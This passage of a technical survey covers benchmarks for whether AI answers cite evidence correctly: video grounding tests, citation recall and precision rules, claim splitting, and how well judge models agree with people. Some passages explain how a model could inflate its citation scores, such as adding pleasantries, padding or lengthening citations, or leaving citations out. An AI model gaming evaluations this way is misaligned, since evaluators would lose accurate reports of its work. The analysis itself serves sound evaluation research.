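Three people each answered the same 200 test questions, and their average EG-F1 was 56.3. Most of the missing points come from the similarity threshold, which sets how closely a description must match the reference. At the loosest setting, people scored 84.6. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, with the time threshold unchanged, lowered the score to 47.7. The intervals were the same, so people had found the right moments but described them in words that the embedding model didn't place close enough to the reference. Raising the time threshold as well lowered the score by another 11 points.

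The strict settings also inflate the relative gap between people and models. People scored about 3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Luna at (0.3, 0.5), but 18 times as high at (0.5, 0.75). The loosest setting is probably the best guide to whether a model found the evidence, but it could also accept wrong descriptions. "Connect the positive to LED" and "Connect the negative to LED" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings are probably similar, and even a high threshold doesn't guarantee that a description is correct.

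Human accuracy needs a different explanation. The strict and relaxed figures together imply that people's answers were fully correct on 57% of the questions, partially correct on 29% and wrong on 15%. Invalid questions could account for perhaps 4 points of that. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, is unlikely to have lowered the scores, because in a check on 200 model answers it disagreed with people seven times and scored the answer too high each time. It seems more likely that people left out details that GPT-4o had put in the reference answer. For most question types, GPT-4o was also instructed to keep questions short and low in detail, which would make it harder to know how much to include.

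A model that scored 57 on strict accuracy would thus match people but still have room to improve. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the standard setting gives models 64 frames per video. That is about one every 2.8 seconds for a video of average length, which makes it hard to tell exactly when a four-second event starts and ends.

### Where in the frame

In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask models to show where the evidence is in the frame as well as when it appears. A model must return an answer, the relevant time segments, and a mask for each object that serves as evidence. A mask marks the object's exact pixels in each frame as it moves. If the question is why a man fell, the evidence is the man and the ladder that slipped, during the seconds when it happened.

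The main test, ST-Evidence-Gen, has 2,706 questions on 2,548 videos. For most of them, annotators drew the masks at six frames per second, and for the rest Wang and colleagues reused hand-drawn masks from an older dataset. Researchers then reviewed the annotations. To check that the marked objects matter, Wang and colleagues pixelated them in the videos for 200 questions. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 61.1%, but only to 76.4% when they pixelated other regions instead. The marked objects therefore carry information, but the model still answered most questions correctly without seeing them clearly, probably helped by the answer options.

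The models again receive the right video. The mask score averages how well the masks overlap and how well their outlines match.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean IoP | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 83.7 | 42.8 | 57.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 83.6 | 38.4 | 50.6 | 41.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 82.6 | 30.6 | 41.6 | 41.9 |
| UniPixel-7B | 75.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 40.3 |
| UniPixel-7B, trained on evidence | 76.0 | 21.1 | 37.1 | 54.1 |

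The top three models are about a point apart in answer accuracy but 12 points apart in IoU. Size alone didn't help much with locating evidence in time. Going from 3 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 72.4 to 76.2, but the average of its IoU and IoP only rose from 24.6 to 25.3. The newer Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters, reached 38.6 on that average. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

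The mask scores of the first three models are hard to interpret because these models can't draw video masks. They describe the object in words, and a smaller model, UniPixel-3B, draws the mask. Wang and colleagues tested this arrangement on 100 questions and got a mask score of 44.7 with descriptions written by people and 25.6 with Gemini-2.5-Pro's. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the model's choice of evidence. But even with human descriptions, the drawing step loses more than half the available points.

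A second test, ST-Evidence-MCQ, uses multiple choice instead of asking the model to draw. For each of its 1,298 questions, the model picks an answer, then one of four sets of time segments, then a marked object from four images.

| Model | Answer | Time | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 81.2 | 50.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.4 | 78.8 | 36.3 |

The two models seem to answer about equally well. Gemini is much better at picking the time, but its accuracy at choosing the object is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Each choice is a separate question, so the test shows whether a model can recognise good evidence, but not whether it would cite that evidence with its answer. Checking whether an answer depended on the footage at all requires yet another kind of test.

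### Agents that have to find the video

*Video-DCI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that search a collection of videos and cite intervals from what they watched. The agents work from the pictures alone, without titles, transcripts or web search. In the first of two tasks, the agent gets a description of a moment and has to find it among ten videos. The second task has 400 questions, each with evidence spread over at least two videos from a set of about 18. The average set runs for 49 minutes, of which about one minute is reference evidence, so a lucky guess is far less likely than in NExT-GQA.

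The makers also had a second annotator search all the videos for evidence outside the reference set that supported the answer. If the annotator found any, the makers rewrote or dropped the question.

Yang and colleagues record what each agent's search returned, which frames it saw, what it kept and what it finally cited. These are the results for finding a single moment, in percent:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
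|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the right video | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Saw a frame from the right moment | 84.7 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Cited the right video and no other | 57.1 | 71.2 | 85.9 |
| Cited an interval with IoU ≥ 0.5 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 55.3 |

The agents saw the right moment slightly more often than people did, but cited it about half as often. The human figures come from three people and 50 tasks, so they are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

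Showing an agent more frames doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro looked at nine evenly spaced frames from every video instead of searching. It saw the right moment 94.0% of the time, up from 74.0% when it searched, but its final choice of video was right only 46.8% of the time, down from 56.0%. Its intervals were somewhat better, and 29.2% reached an IoU of 0.5, up from 23.0%.

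On questions that need several videos, the agents also see less of the evidence:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the right videos that search returned | 70.3% | 60.3% | 61.1% |
| Share of reference intervals seen | 40.4% | 32.4% | 52.4% |
| Share of the right videos cited | 46.8% | 46.1% | 58.6% |
| Average coverage of reference intervals | 10.6% | 9.1% | 23.8% |
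| Answer grade, from 1 to 5 | 2.53 | 2.25 | 3.46 |

Coverage may be so low partly because the citations are short. An agent first inspects a six-second window, which it can widen to about 20 seconds, while the average reference interval lasts 18.4 seconds. If GPT-5.6 Sol had cited a six-second window entirely within every reference interval it saw, its coverage would still be only about 40.4% × 6/18.4 = 13%, even though the IoP of those citations would be 1. Reporting IoP next to coverage would show how many citations are wrong and how many are merely short.

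Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the reference intervals on 115 questions, without telling it they were correct. Coverage rose from 10.0% to 67.6%, but the answer grade rose only from 2.61 to 3.00. The agent was apparently failing to interpret the evidence, or to combine it across videos, as well as failing to find it.

Other benchmarks for video agents cover only part of this. In *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (2026), an agent ranks a collection of videos and gives an interval in the top one, but does not have to answer a question. In *LongVidSearch* (2026), the agent searches one long video for clips, reads their captions, and submits an answer with a list of clip numbers. The evaluator measures the accuracy of the answer and the resources the search used, so a good answer with a poor list can still score well. *Video-Browser* (2025) and *VideoResearchAgent* (2026)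 send agents to the open web for videos. *Video-Browser* requires an answer grounded in video evidence. In *VideoResearchAgent*, the agent can watch a chosen stretch of a video but submits only an answer.

On the open web, even deciding whether an agent found the right video is difficult, because people upload the same footage more than once. *Beyond Closed-Pool Video Retrieval* (2026) accepts a video if its web address exactly matches the reference, and otherwise compares the content of the two videos. Timestamps can also differ between copies. If the agent's copy lacks the reference video's 30-second introduction, the clerk's explanation runs from 10 to 30 seconds instead of 40 to 60. A correct citation to that copy then has an IoU of 0 with the reference unless the scorer first aligns the two videos.

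## Testing whether a cited passage supports a claim

Nobody can mark reference evidence for a question that someone typed into a search engine a minute ago. A scorer can still check whether an answer's own citations back it up. The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Decide which claims need a citation.
3. Collect the passages that each of those claims cites.
4. Test whether the passages support the claim.

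A person or a judge model can test whether a cited passage supports a claim. The judge is either a general language model given a prompt or an entailment model, which is trained specifically to decide whether one text implies another.

### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined the two scores that later work adapts. Their benchmark, ALCE, treats each sentence of an answer as a claim and has models cite passages of 100 words. Let $C$ be the set of passages that a claim $s$ cites, and let $\phi(\text{text}, s)$ be 1 if the entailment model decides that the text implies $s$, and 0 otherwise. Then:

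$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \iff C \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C, s) = 1$$

$$c \text{ is irrelevant} \iff \phi(c, s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A claim has a recall of 1 if its cited passages, joined together, support it. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the claim alone but the claim's other citations together do. Any other citation has a precision of 1 if its claim has a recall of 1. Citation recall is the average recall over all claims, and citation precision is the average precision over all citations.

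Suppose an answer says "Alder's new library opened in 2016 and cost $4 million" and cites three passages. The first gives the date, the second gives the cost, and the third lists the library's opening hours. Together they support the claim, so recall is 1. The first two passages are relevant because removing either would leave part of the claim unsupported. The third is irrelevant because it supports no part of the claim and the other two suffice. Precision is therefore 2/3.

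The rule doesn't require the smallest possible set of citations. If two passages each give both the date and the cost, both count as relevant, which suits readers who like to see an important claim confirmed twice. But the rule handles repeated partial support badly. If the passage giving the opening hours is replaced with a second one giving only the date, the claim is still supported when either date passage is removed. Both therefore count as irrelevant and precision falls to 1/3, although the new passage is more useful than the old one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and attribute it to the entailment model, which can't recognise partial support.

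The scores distinguish correct answers from supported ones. In one test on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as those ChatGPT wrote with passages to read (38.3% versus 40.4%), but their citation recall was much lower (26.7% versus 73.6%).

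### The 2023 study of search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations. Human annotators checked each sentence in an answer against the web pages it cited and rated how useful the whole answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
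|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

The study is best known for finding that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Much of the shortfall came from YouChat, which often left out citations. For the other three engines, an average of 65.0% of sentences were fully supported. The answers are from February and March 2023, so the numbers are out of date.

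Bing Chat had the best precision of the four engines but the least useful answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, which were fully supported but didn't answer the question. Precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 across the engines, though four data points are too few to establish much of a pattern.

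### Partial support and repeated citations

Annotators in that study rated each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation with partial support counts toward precision only if the claim's citations together fully support the claim and none does so alone. This fixes the flaw in ALCE's rule, because two passages with the same date can both count.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, also give partial credit for recall. Their judge, GPT-4o, gives a claim 1 if its citations fully support it, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it. For precision, a citation only has to support some key point of the claim. These are the scores for the library claim if every judge applies its rule correctly, with recall first and precision second:

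| What the cited passages contain | ALCE | Liu, Zhang and Liang | LongCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date; cost; opening hours | 1, 2/3 | 1, 2/3 | 1, 2/3 |
| Date; date again; cost | 1, 1/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Date and cost; date again | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Date and cost; both again | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Date only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

The last row matters most because the agent may have found the date and made up the cost, yet LongCite's rule still gives the citation full precision. That is reasonable if precision is only meant to catch useless citations, but then high precision doesn't mean the claims are safe to believe.

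LongCite's prompt makes the scale even less clear. It defines full support as support for "most information" in the statement, but also limits that label to statements that are almost identical to parts of the passage. A statement can count as partially supported even if the passage contradicts a small part of it. The claim could therefore still get 0.5 if the source gives the library's cost as $6 million.

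Scores under different rules aren't comparable. On the same set of answers, the LongCite-8B model scored 79.7 for citation precision under LongCite's method and 39.5 under ALCE's. The methods also use different judges, which probably explains part of the gap. Human raters gave the model 88.9, but they followed LongCite's standard, so their score doesn't show which standard is better.

### Claims without citations

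ALCE gives any sentence without a citation a recall of 0. Gao and colleagues justify this by noting that almost every sentence in their models' answers contained information that needed a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang exclude sentences that make no statement about the outside world, such as an offer to say more. They keep obvious facts, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. LongCite gives an uncited sentence a recall of 1 if its judge classifies the sentence as an introduction, a transition, or a summary or inference based on earlier parts of the answer.

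Suppose an answer has ten sentences. Four are pleasantries such as "Here is what I found", and six state facts. Three of those six have full support, and the other three have no citation.

| Method | Calculation | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| LongCite | (3 + 4) of 10 | 0.70 |

A model can raise its LongCite score by adding pleasantries. The exemption of inferences from the citation requirement is a bigger problem, because a model could get full recall for a false conclusion drawn from well-cited facts.

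Requiring a citation for everything also has drawbacks. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as checkable claims can penalise a model unfairly. *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (2024) scores only answers with at least one citation, on the grounds that a model with no relevant source should say so and cite nothing. However, a model can then avoid a bad score by leaving out citations altogether.

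### Claims that change when split

Sentences are easy to identify, but they often contain several claims. Splitting the library sentence into "opened in 2016" and "cost $4 million" lets a scorer credit one part and reject the other. Each part must keep the meaning it had in the sentence, but splitting often changes it.

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives a simple example in which a program splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize into separate claims. The second claim is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A judge who sees only that claim can't know who "he" is, so another step replaces "he" with Einstein's name.

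Splitting a claim into short facts can drop a date or condition, and the omission is hard to notice. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Its smallest facts include "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a source that counts the overseas departments would appear to contradict. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this problem, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim fail. TriQua shows the judge the main statement and its two conditions together but scores them as three units, so a wrong year fails only one of the three. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores with its main judge model differed from those based on human annotation by 0.082 on average. The improvement is small, since the difference was 0.090 for a method that keeps such claims whole and 0.085 for one that splits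 them into short facts.

Splitting a sentence can also remove the connection between two facts. "The library opened late because the builder went bankrupt" becomes "The library opened late" and "The builder went bankrupt". The sources may support both facts without supporting the claim that one caused the other. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore prompts a model to list causal, temporal and other links before splitting a sentence.

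After splitting a sentence into parts and judging each one, the scorer has to combine the verdicts. Under the rule in *CLATTER* (2025), a claim is supported only if every part is, so one bad split can make a supported claim fail. For example, *CLATTER*'s prompt splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into parts that include "the doors are paint", which a careful judge would reject.

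### Which passages to test, and how much of them

Writers often put one group of citations after several sentences. Suppose an answer reads "The library opened in 2016. It cost $4 million", followed by two citations, one for the date and one for the cost. A reader can check both sentences against these citations. But if the scorer assigns citations only to the sentence that contains them, the first sentence has none, and recall is 1/2. ALCE's precision is also 1/2, because the passage with the date is irrelevant to the cost. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a model decide which citations belong to a sentence from its meaning and context.

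Some claims also need evidence from more than one passage, even after they are split. Alder's two-year total of 650 permits, for example, needs figures from two pages. ALCE's precision rule handles this well if the judge can add, because the claim loses its support when either page is removed. Checking whether each page supports some key point of the claim is less reliable here, because neither page contains the number 650 and a judge looking for that number might reject both.

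Many entailment models can read only a short text, so a scorer that cuts a long web page to fit may remove the supporting sentence. *L-CiteEval* (2024) uses an entailment model that accepts longer inputs for this reason. ALCE and LongCite show the judge only the cited passage, but a short passage can lose its context. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored citations lower than people did because the passages often contained unclear phrases such as "he/she" and "our method". Hirsch and colleagues checked word-for-word extracts from two research systems against their source documents, and 3.8% and 6.4% failed because they had lost necessary context.

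Longer citations avoid some of these failures, but they also make it easier to get a high score. A model that cited the entire source for every claim would have excellent recall and precision, since each citation would contain the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average length of the cited text, which was 220 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for GPT-4o and 85 for LongCite-8B.

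### Testing relevance instead of support

A precision prompt can also test for the wrong thing. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a research agent with a reward that includes citation recall and precision. Their published prompts closely follow LongCite's. For precision, the judge labels the cited text "Relevant" if it supports some key points of the claim and "Irrelevant" if the claim is almost unrelated to it.

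A passage that says the library cost $6 million fits neither label, because it contradicts the claim but is clearly related to it. LongCite's version labels a passage irrelevant if it is inconsistent with all of the claim's key points, and DeepRubric's version leaves that clause out. A judge might well call a contradicting passage relevant. The claim should still fail the separate recall test, so the mistake does little harm to the combined score. However, an agent that regularly cites sources that contradict its claims could still have high precision.

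DeepRubric's formula also gives one precision score per claim rather than one per citation. A claim with one good passage and nine useless ones can therefore have a precision of 1, even though precision is meant to detect useless citations. Another part of the reward slightly favours answers with more distinct citations, up to six, so an agent has a small incentive to add citations it doesn't need.

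Even when the prompt works as intended, the standard for precision is looser than the standard for recall. Hirsch and colleagues used LongCite's precision prompt on reports from one research system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and found a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. Missing citations also lower recall, so the different standards explain only part of the gap.

### Where support and matching disagree

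The question about Alder's permits in 2018 and 2019 has already shown that support and matching can disagree. The first two rows of this table are the earlier cases, and the last two are new:

| Answer and citation | Support test | Reference matching |
|---|---|---|
| 650, citing the five-year table that nobody marked | passes | fails |
| 640, citing both marked pages | fails | passes |
| "Alder issued 310 permits in 2018", citing that year's page | passes | finds half the evidence |
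| "Alder's school hall has 650 seats", citing the page that describes it | passes | fails |

The support test is right in the first two rows because it doesn't depend on which pages the annotators marked. *One Fact, Many Places* estimates how often good evidence lies outside the reference set. It examined 200 questions from MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which models choose quotations to cite from a list of 15. For 28% of the questions it could assess, a quotation outside the reference set was enough to establish a required fact. Claude did the annotation, and two people checked a sample.

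These alternatives change the rankings as well as the scores. When the study gave credit for equivalent evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th among 91 systems, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. In 46% of the questions, some reference quotations repeated each other, so a system had to cite the same fact more than once to get full recall. This favoured systems that cited many quotations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which fell at least ten places, cited about five quotations per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited two or fewer.

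Reference evidence can also be wrong. The same study checked 220 questions from another benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, and found that 12 had the wrong pages marked, for example because someone had used the printed page number instead of the position in the file. These mistakes don't affect a test of whether the cited passage supports the claim.

Matching does better in the last two rows. A support test checks only the claims an answer makes, so it can't detect a missing claim or an irrelevant one. Gao and colleagues showed this by using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts. ALCE reports correctness alongside the citation scores partly to expose this shortcut. Matching would also expose it whenever the top result wasn't in the reference evidence.

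Matching by page number also needs no judge, so it gives the same result every time. Judges disagree about support often enough that *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) bases its measure on reference labels. Judges also can't yet simply replace annotation, since two open vision-language models in *One Fact, Many Places* failed to reproduce the sets of equivalent evidence.

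## How well automatic judges agree with people about support

Benchmark makers usually test an automatic judge before relying on its scores. They have people label whether the cited passages support a sample of claims, run the judge on the same sample, and compare the verdicts. It helps if at least two people label each claim independently, because their agreement shows how clear-cut the task is. If two people agree on only 80% of claims, a judge that agrees with each of them on 80% may be about as good as a person.

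### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that two labellers put in the same category. It can be misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose a person marks 90 of 100 claims as supported. A judge that marks every claim as supported agrees with that person 90% of the time, even though it can't detect an unsupported claim.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

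$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
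| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Makes five errors of each kind | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Makes five errors of each kind, on an even sample | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Kappa depends on the mix of claims in the sample, so kappas from different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable. It also doesn't show whether the judge more often overstates or understates support, and so whether its scores are too high or too low.

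### From entailment classifiers to language models

ALCE's judge was a trained entailment model. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) compared smaller models of this kind, fine-tuned on data from related tasks, with large language models that were only prompted. On answers from Microsoft's New Bing, GPT-4 was the most accurate, at about 85%. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was grading its own output, which the paper warns may have biased the result. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested a wider range of judges, including a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and concluded that judging support automatically was still very challenging.

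### The TREC comparison

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, has a track for systems that retrieve documents and write cited answers from them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human annotators with GPT-4o on 45 submissions' answers to 36 queries. Both judged whether the first passage cited in each sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

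For 22 of the queries, annotators worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with it on 56% of 6,742 labels. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and agreed on 72% of 4,165. Kappa, calculated from the label counts, is about 0.33 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. Agreement in the second group may be inflated, because annotators could have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves.

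These are the from-scratch results, as percentages of all labels. (Four of the cells follow from the totals by subtraction.)

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Person: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Person: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 |

GPT-4o gave a higher support label than the annotators in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. When annotators found no support, GPT-4o gave the same label only 39% of the time. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5, the average citation scored 0.64 with GPT-4o and 0.53 with the annotators.

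Some of the disagreements came from annotators' mistakes rather than from GPT-4o being too lenient. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On the from-scratch queries, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original annotator 31% of the time. Some annotators had missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Others seem to have accepted claims because they already knew the topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or labeling a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

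The relabelling covered only the labels on which GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed, so it doesn't measure the overall accuracy of either. If the extra person had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed, that person would have matched GPT-4o on roughly 78% of all labels and the annotators on roughly 70%. The extra person can also be wrong, but the result shows that some of the apparent judge errors are annotator errors.

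A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more consistently than the extra person did. This is weak evidence in GPT-4o's favour, since language models may share biases. Both models labelled about half of the disputed passages as partial support, while the extra person labelled half of them as full support.

GPT-4o ranked the submissions much as people did, although agreement on single citations was low. Kendall's tau was above 0.79. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so the rankings agreed on about nine pairs in ten. Averaging over many sentences removes much of the random error, and overscoring every system by the same amount doesn't change their order. It does raise the scores, so a judge like this is better for comparing systems than for estimating what share of a system's citations support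 its answer.

The track's next edition moved to longer queries and kept the sentence-by-sentence support check (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). In a different 2025 track, on helping readers assess whether news is trustworthy, an automatic judge's ranking of reports had a tau of 0.872 with the human ranking (*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, 2026). That judge checked whether a report covered the points in a rubric, not whether its citations supported it.

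### What recent agreement figures measure

Several recent benchmarks report much higher agreement than TREC, but their judges were answering different questions.

| Source | What the judge decided | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADQA | Is the answer correct, partly correct or wrong? | Answers that don't exactly match the key | – | 0.88 (weighted) |
| *EVIDENT* | Which of four outcomes did the agent's run have? | 126 runs | 91.3% | 0.86 |
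| Hirsch and colleagues | Which of six labels fits the sentence? | 50 sentences | 76% | 0.62 |
| Thakur and colleagues, from scratch | Does the passage give full, partial or no support? | 6,742 sentence–passage pairs | 56% | 0.33 |

MADQA's 0.88 doesn't measure agreement about support, because the judge only compares an answer with an answer key. It is also a weighted kappa, where confusing "correct" with "wrong" counts four times as much as confusing "correct" with "partly correct". The same weighting would raise the TREC kappa from 0.33 to about 0.51. The 0.88 leaves out the roughly 50% of answers that match the key exactly, which is fair because including them would have made agreement look even better. MADQA also revised the judge's prompt over several rounds of human review, which raised agreement on held-out samples from 82% to 90%.

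*EVIDENT*'s four outcomes are failure, success without seeing the required evidence, success with claims that go beyond the evidence, and fully grounded success. The 91.3% agreement therefore partly reflects judgments about whether the agent completed the task, which are easier than judgments about whether the evidence supports its claims. On tasks that depend on images or icons, the main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, always agreed with people about task completion but disagreed with them about grounded success in 12% of runs. Two other judges reached 88.1% and 92.1% agreement overall. *EVIDENT* doesn't report how often people agreed with each other on these 126 runs, so it is hard to tell how close the judges come to that level.

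*EVIDENT* also had three people review all 27 runs by a Gemini agent that the judge had marked as successful without the required evidence. All three agreed with the judge on 25 of them. This is good evidence that the judge rarely applies this label wrongly, but the review covered only runs with the label, so it doesn't measure how many the judge missed.

Hirsch and colleagues do report how well people agree with each other. Their judge labels a sentence from a research agent as, for example, unsupported by the agent's sources, supported but uncited, or free of problems. Two people labelled each sentence, with a kappa of 0.71, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's kappa against the settled labels was 0.62. The judge matched those labels on 76% of sentences, but with only 50 sentences the 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether the judge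 is less reliable than a person.

Ma and colleagues compared the average grades that CiteVQA's judge gave, on its scale of 0 to 5, with those of human experts on 200 samples:

| | GPT-5.4's citations | GPT-5.4's answers | Gemini-3.1-Pro's citations | Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B (the benchmark's judge) | 3.08 | 4.42 | 4.12 | 4.57 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.87 | 4.51 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
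| Human experts | 2.92 | 4.44 | 4.03 | 4.59 |

The judge's and the experts' average grades are close, and a Friedman test, which checks whether some graders tend to grade higher than others on the same items, found no significant difference. But these results don't show that the judge and the experts agree about individual citations. Randomly shuffling the judge's grades among the samples would leave its average unchanged, and the test would probably still find no significant difference. It would be more useful to know how often the judge and the experts agree on whether a citation reaches the pass mark of 4.

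### What the judge gets to see

Agreement also depends on how the evidence reaches the judge. An agent that operates websites can leave dozens of screenshots behind. In *EVIDENT*'s standard method, a model first writes down the text and visual details of each screenshot, and the judge then checks the agent's claims against those notes. The researchers compared this with giving the judge the screenshots directly, using the same judge model, runs and human labels. The figures are agreement with people, by the length of the run:

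| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots at once, at reduced size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus earlier machine-read text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Shrinking the screenshots loses small print, and splitting them into groups separates evidence that belongs together. The gap of at least 17 points is larger than the differences between the three judge models, so a benchmark could gain more from preparing the evidence well than from changing the judge. A model that can read many full-size images at once might need the notes less.

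The notes can also lose evidence. In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and mentioned its round top and slim legs, which the product photo showed. The notes left those details out, so all three judges wrongly marked the answer as not fully grounded.

Better notes wouldn't settle every disagreement, because people and automatic judges with the same information can apply different standards for how much checking is enough. Another agent used a site's search box and reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning. The human annotator and one judge accepted the search result as evidence, while the other two judges required the agent to open the city's alerts page.

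### Correcting a score for judge errors

If a benchmark's makers know how often the judge errs in each direction, they can estimate what the score would have been without the errors. Two rates matter. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly supported claims that the judge accepts. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of truly unsupported claims that it rejects. If $\theta$ is the true share of supported claims and $p$ is the share the judge accepts, then:

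$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect disease tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 50% of an agent's claims. The corrected support rate is (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 308 are supported, and the judge accepts 292 of those. It also accepts 208 of the 692 unsupported claims, so about 42% of the 500 claims it accepts are unsupported.

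This judge would overstate any true rate below 86% and understate any true rate above it. It would also shrink the differences between agents, so two agents whose true rates are 20 points apart would appear 13 points apart.

MADQA applies the correction to its accuracy scores. On 200 human-checked answers, its judge had a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 1.000, so a raw score of 80% becomes 81.6%. Support scores can need a much larger correction. If we take the TREC annotators' from-scratch labels as the truth and count partial support as support, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.39.

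The formula treats those labels as the truth, which is a strong assumption, as the relabelling showed. It also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the human-labelled sample as on the claims being scored, though the share of supported claims can differ between the two. Finally, $q_0 + q_1$ must be greater than 1. If it equals 1, the judge accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

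The correction also adds uncertainty, because people estimate the two error rates from a limited sample. Suppose the error rates in the example came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and the judge then scored 1,000 new ones. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 41%. Most of that width comes from estimating specificity, so having the judge score more claims would barely narrow it.

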